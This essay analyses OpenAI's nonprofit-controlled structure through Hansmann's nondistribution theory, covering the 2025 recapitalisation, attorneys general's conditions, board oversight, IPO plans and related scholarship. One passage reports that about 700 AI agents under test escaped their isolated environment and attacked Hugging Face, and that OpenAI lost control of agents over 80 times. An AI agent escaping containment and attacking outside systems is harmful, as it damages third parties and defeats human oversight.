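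Insiders can also profit from companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, signed about two months after the recapitalisation. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Altman had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. Hansmann's rule allows a nonprofit to buy from its directors at a fair price. *OpenAI Report Card* doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid, but if it did, the excess would be a hidden payout to the people in control.

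### What the attorneys general required

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalisation, on conditions that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out.

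A PBC's directors normally balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit. On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee also has an effective right of approval over the Group's actions in this area. It can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair can't sit on the Group's board. The other main conditions were:

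- a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, within a year
- a majority of independent directors on the Group's board, which itself judges who is independent
- a public report on progress towards the mission, at least once a year
- regular meetings with Bonta's office, and 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights

Unlike the nondistribution constraint, the mission-only duty leaves the financial gains in place but requires directors to ignore them. An outsider can check whether a nonprofit paid a dividend, but will find it much harder to learn why a board thought a model was safe enough to release.

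The scope of the duty is also unclear, since OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty because it doesn't clearly cover other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

Bonta can take disputes over the memorandum to court. In the 80,000 Hours episode, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original plan, says that shareholders with at least 2% could also sue directors for putting profit before safety. Those shareholders would have little reason to sue if neglecting safety was making them money.

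### The first year

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that its questions had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts this in OpenAI's favour but found no public sign that the Foundation had hired any staff to oversee the Group. Without such staff, the work falls to part-time directors. As of September, OpenAI had not published its first annual report, which was due in October.

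On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board. This met the condition for a second director who isn't also on the Group's board, about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Christiano's expertise may matter more than his vote, since Whitmer had worried that the seat would go to someone who knew little about AI safety.

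Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but the legal mission had not changed. Ebrahim noticed that a tax filing from late 2025 no longer described the goal as AI that "safely benefits humanity". The new wording matches the purpose in the 2020 certificate, which also mentions safe development. The change in wording may still reflect a change in priorities.

The most serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the agent testing but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. It learned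 that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty. The events show poor supervision, but they don't show that directors put profit first or even knew of the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing its investigation.

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. He also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his inquiry after admitting that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices (Boone,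 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

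Bonta brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could have used against a company not controlled by a nonprofit. Because the Foundation is a defendant, any penalties against it would come out of charitable assets.

### The listing and the Foundation's money

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman called September an "ill-advised moment" to go public and moved the listing to 2027. In November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready to go public in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

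Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September. A 26% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $222 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so new shares have probably reduced the Foundation's percentage. In March the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5% of the stake, whereas a private foundation would have to pay out 5%.

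The Foundation could keep control after a listing, because its right to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock and doesn't depend on the size of its stake. But under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock, and most of its members also sit on the Group's board.

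## How the theory was used for and against nonprofit control of OpenAI

Some legal scholars have explicitly applied Hansmann's ideas to OpenAI. Most people who fought over the company's restructuring reasoned similarly without relying on him.

### Capital, purpose and the ban on profits

In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, Jones asks whether a charity that needs investors can keep to Hansmann's nondistribution constraint. Since 1998, after pressure from nonprofit hospitals that were short of capital, American tax authorities have let a charity share profits with investors in a joint venture, provided the charity keeps control. Jones calls this a "watered-down" version of the constraint, and OpenAI relied on it in 2019. He thinks that investors who accepted a cap on returns of 100 times their money arguably gave up nothing they could have expected from an ordinary start-up. By 2024 they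 wanted the cap removed anyway, and Jones concludes that investors reject even limits they may never reach.

The shortage of capital is consistent with Hansmann's theory, but the profit cap may have limited investors more than Jones supposes. He applies the hundredfold limit to Microsoft's $13 billion investment, which would have allowed it $1.3 trillion. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that Microsoft's profits would stop at $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Venture capitalists usually look for ten times theirs, so an investor facing that cap had an ordinary financial reason to object.

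Jones was also writing when the end of nonprofit control looked certain. Investors ended up getting ordinary shares while the nonprofit kept control, which suggests that the cap on their returns was a bigger obstacle to raising money than nonprofit control was.

Hwang and Lund start from the puzzle of Denmark's foundation-owned companies. Many businesses controlled by nonprofits do well without shareholders to discipline their managers, even when they sell things that buyers can easily judge. Buyers can now also consult rankings and reviews of colleges and hospitals. Hwang and Lund count AI among the industries that the older theories don't explain.

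They propose that a believable purpose can substitute for shareholders. It helps managers settle trade-offs. For example, the clothing company Patagonia expanded its repair and second-hand business knowing that this would reduce its sales of new clothes. Staff who believe in the purpose work harder, accept lower pay and resist managers who stray from it. The ban on paying out profits makes the purpose believable, because employees know that no shareholder will profit from their extra effort.

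This is close to Hansmann's theory. Like a donor, someone who takes a lower salary to serve a cause can't easily check whether the work serves it.

Their evidence is weaker on whether the legal form matters. They cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which found that firms with a clear purpose had better financial results and share performance. Nonprofits have no shares, so the study shows at most that purpose helps companies. Successful companies may also find it easier to convince staff that their work has a purpose.

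OpenAI is a difficult case for them too. They read the staff revolt of November 2023 as employees defending the mission against directors with "bruised egos". But they also argue that financial rewards can crowd out commitment to a purpose, and OpenAI's employees had a lot of equity at stake. Employees could have signed the letter to protect either the mission or their equity.

Hwang and Lund contrast the revolt at OpenAI with one at Amazon in 2018, when more than 450 employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police. Amazon refused. Hwang and Lund think nonprofits give employees more room to enforce a mission. A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave and had an offer from Microsoft, while the Amazon signatories were a tiny part of its workforce.

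Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur make an argument closer to contract failure in *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. People now use AI models for legal research, medical advice and teaching. Societies have traditionally left producing knowledge to universities, research institutes and libraries, which may not pay out their surplus. Ofir and Levine-Schnur think OpenAI's structure combines the weaknesses of nonprofits and for-profit companies, because its nonprofit lacks a charity's independent board and enforceable mission, and its company doesn't face the usual pressure from shareholders and takeover bids.

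The point about advice fits Hansmann's theory well, since someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem often can't tell whether the answer is right. Ofir and Levine-Schnur also argue that knowledge is a public good, but this fits OpenAI less well because OpenAI can refuse access to people who don't pay. Denmark's foundation-owned companies have done well enough, at least financially, to suggest that mixed structures aren't bound to fail.

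### Whom a ban on profits could protect

The theory applies most easily to donors, because the ban on distributing profits at least kept OpenAI's directors from pocketing donations. But donations soon became a tiny part of OpenAI's spending, so a structure designed mainly for donors would now protect very few of the people with something at stake.

Paying customers can see whether a chatbot's code runs or its letter reads well, but not how thoroughly OpenAI tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and they may never find out that a medical answer was wrong. A ban on profits would reduce the temptation to skimp on this hidden work. But customers can cancel and try a rival. Hansmann argued similarly that there were no nonprofit drug makers in 1980 because people buy medicines in small, separate purchases and can switch easily. Independent testing might reassure customers at a lower cost than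 changing who owns the company.

OpenAI's mission helped it recruit people from companies that paid more, and those recruits had reason to want an assurance that nobody would profit privately from the pay they gave up. But since 2019, many employees have received a share of the profits. The nondistribution constraint can't reassure them that others won't profit from cutting corners when they would profit from it themselves.

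Contract failure doesn't describe the risk to the general public, because most of the people an unsafe AI system could harm have bought nothing from OpenAI and have no agreement with it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Giving customers better information wouldn't solve the problem, since a perfectly informed customer might still buy a dangerous product if the danger fell on someone else.

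Glaeser and Shleifer's model shows how far the constraint could still help. Let quality now mean measures that protect outsiders, and suppose customers don't care about them at all, so that m, the amount they knock off the price for each missing unit, is zero. With the original figures (b = 4, d = 0.5 and a promised quality of 10), the results are:

| | Business | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Protection delivered | 4 | 8 |
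| Price | 80 | 80 |
| Founder's payoff | 48 | 16 |

The nonprofit still protects outsiders better, because its founder gains less by skimping. But the founder now does three times as well with a business. In the earlier example, customers who cared about quality paid a nonprofit enough extra to make up for the lost profits, but nobody does here. A selfish founder would therefore never choose a nonprofit, and one who already had would want to get out.

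A ban on profits could therefore help the public, but the market won't supply one. It would take founders who want the ban for its own sake, as OpenAI's founders said they did, and someone who can enforce it later. Even then, the ban would remove only the financial motive for taking risks. A founder who wants to build AGI first, out of ambition or a sincere belief that others would do it worse, may take the same risks without profiting. The usual remedies for externalities are liability, taxes and regulation, which would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

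### Control against capital

In April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. The campaign behind the letter later tracked OpenAI's compliance. The letter's signatories included former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

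They argued that building AGI is only a means to OpenAI's legal purpose, and that the two can conflict. For example, OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. A nonprofit's directors have a duty to do this if the mission requires it, while directors who answer to shareholders would find it very hard.

The signatories also asked who could enforce that duty. The attorneys general could act for the public under the existing structure. Under the plan, only shareholders, who gain from profit, could have sued the new company's directors over how they balanced profit against public benefit. This argument addresses the gap in Hansmann's theory. The public can't switch to another provider, so it needs an official who can sue on its behalf.

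They thought no price could make up for the nonprofit losing control of OpenAI. They compared the plan to a charity whose mission was the safe use of nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI's defence was that it needed ordinary shares. In a court filing that *Not for Private Gain* quotes, it said that all its significant competitors could offer conventional equity to investors and staff. A serious safety argument for this position is that even perfect nonprofit control over a laboratory that has fallen behind protects nobody, because less careful companies will build the most powerful systems. OpenAI's charter said that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough.

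OpenAI added that its plan would create "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". A foundation with billions to spend could do much good that a board can't do by using a veto.

The signatories replied that staying ahead helps humanity only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than its rivals, and that its duty to the public was the main reason to think it would. They listed reasons to doubt that it would, including a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. They also argued that the nonprofit would merely be exchanging one financial stake for another, and that OpenAI had put no price on the control the nonprofit would give up.

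They also noticed that OpenAI mostly complained about the caps and had not explained why simplifying its shares required ending nonprofit control. The settlement later that year supported their point. OpenAI's argument about capital was a good reason to raise or remove the caps but a poor reason to end nonprofit control.

The letter is less convincing on whether the board would use its control. The signatories knew this was a weakness and asked for directors with relevant expertise and for a staff, a budget and regular information. Without these, the board would have the right to overrule managers but would seldom know when to do so.

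### Musk's claim as a donor

Hansmann's theory fits donors best, and Musk, one of OpenAI's largest donors, sued it. He said he had given about $38 million on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found his claim for breach of charitable trust strong enough to go to trial in April 2026. His evidence included a November 2017 diary entry in which Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI answered that the founders had openly discussed for-profit options that year, and that a nonprofit could not have raised the capital it needed.

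Musk was asking for more than the nondistribution constraint gives a donor. The constraint stops directors from pocketing gifts, but it doesn't require a nonprofit to publish its software or forbid it to own a company, and tax law had allowed charities to share profits with investors for two decades. Musk therefore had to show that OpenAI had made him a separate promise. If it had, contract failure didn't apply to those points, because he could state his terms, see whether OpenAI kept them and sue if it didn't.

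Few donors could afford to do the same, and those who can may have motives of their own. Hwang and Lund use Musk to illustrate what they call donor principal costs, the harm a donor can do by pushing a nonprofit away from its mission. In 2018 he proposed that OpenAI sell itself to Tesla, his car company, and he now owns a competing AI company, xAI. He could still be right in his suit about what OpenAI promised. But the nondistribution constraint restrains only the people who run a nonprofit, not a donor who wants to profit from it.

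### Whether legal form can protect the public

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that arrangements like OpenAI's can do what their designers hope. He studies start-up finance, where formal votes often matter less than who can walk away. Venture capitalists invest in stages, so a company running out of cash has to listen to them. AI companies also depend on large technology firms for computing power, and a famous founder can threaten to leave. Directors chosen to protect the public may give in because they think the company's collapse would be worse for the public. Weiss gives Altman's return as an example.

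He also suspects that independent directors, however well-meaning, know less about the technology than the founders and so may miss a danger that an insider would see. This is a much better reason to put technical experts on the board than to leave safety to insiders, who may have a financial incentive to ignore the dangers they see.

One of Weiss's objections to profit caps is that large technology firms often invest to sell computing services or get early access to a product, and a cap on dividends doesn't limit those gains. This is a serious problem for any theory that relies on stopping payouts.

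He also argues that capped investors become more cautious about money, and so less willing to give up income now for later benefits, including safety. But a cap can also discourage recklessness. Suppose an investor can receive at most $100 million and must choose between a careful plan that pays $100 million for certain and a gamble with equal chances of paying $300 million or nothing. The cap lowers the gamble's average payoff to the investor from $150 million to $50 million, so the careful plan pays more on average. This happens only when the gamble's prize exceeds the cap.

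Weiss also does not think directors need a special kind of company to put safety first, because courts rarely second-guess directors of an ordinary corporation who can plausibly say that caution will be profitable in the long run. That is true, but it only means that directors may put safety first. The signatories of the 2025 letter wanted an obligation that a public official could enforce even when caution would be unprofitable.

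He mainly considers whether governments should require AI companies in general to adopt such structures. He thinks the structures would drive away capital and talent that most start-ups can't do without, though a few elite companies could withstand the loss. OpenAI is one of those few, so this is a much weaker argument against keeping nonprofit control there.

Investors can also undermine a mission through the votes they keep. Hwang and Lund describe the case of Danone, a French food company with a legal commitment to social goals and limits on shareholder voting. It still lost its chief executive in 2021 after a hedge fund with a small stake campaigned against him. Anthropic has a trust that can choose directors and is meant to protect the company's mission, but Hwang and Lund report that a large enough majority of shareholders could rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

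Some European enterprise foundations give some reason for more confidence, but not those that control a company for its income, in Eldar and Orberg's terms. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that sets safety standards for ships and inspects them, is a closer comparison to OpenAI because its foundation exists to protect life, property and the environment. Hwang and Lund explain that a council of 45 people chooses the foundation's board. Employees hold seven of the council's seats, and outside bodies such as the shipowners' and marine insurers' associations appoint nineteen of its members. Many of the people who would suffer from a careless inspection therefore have a say in who runs the company, whereas the public has no such seats at OpenAI.

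Det Norske Veritas also has no outside shareholders, whereas OpenAI has repeatedly had to raise billions of dollars from investors. The leverage that worries Weiss comes largely from this need. A foundation can refuse investors' demands more easily when the company it controls can fund itself.

An outside official can sometimes keep a nonprofit in control even when its own trustees want to sell. In 2002 the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey was negotiating a $12.5 billion sale to protect the finances of the school it supports. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, a judge halted the sale, and the trust abandoned it. The trustees' duty was to the school, but the attorney general was defending local jobs. He argued that the sale could devastate the town, where about 6,200 people worked for the company.
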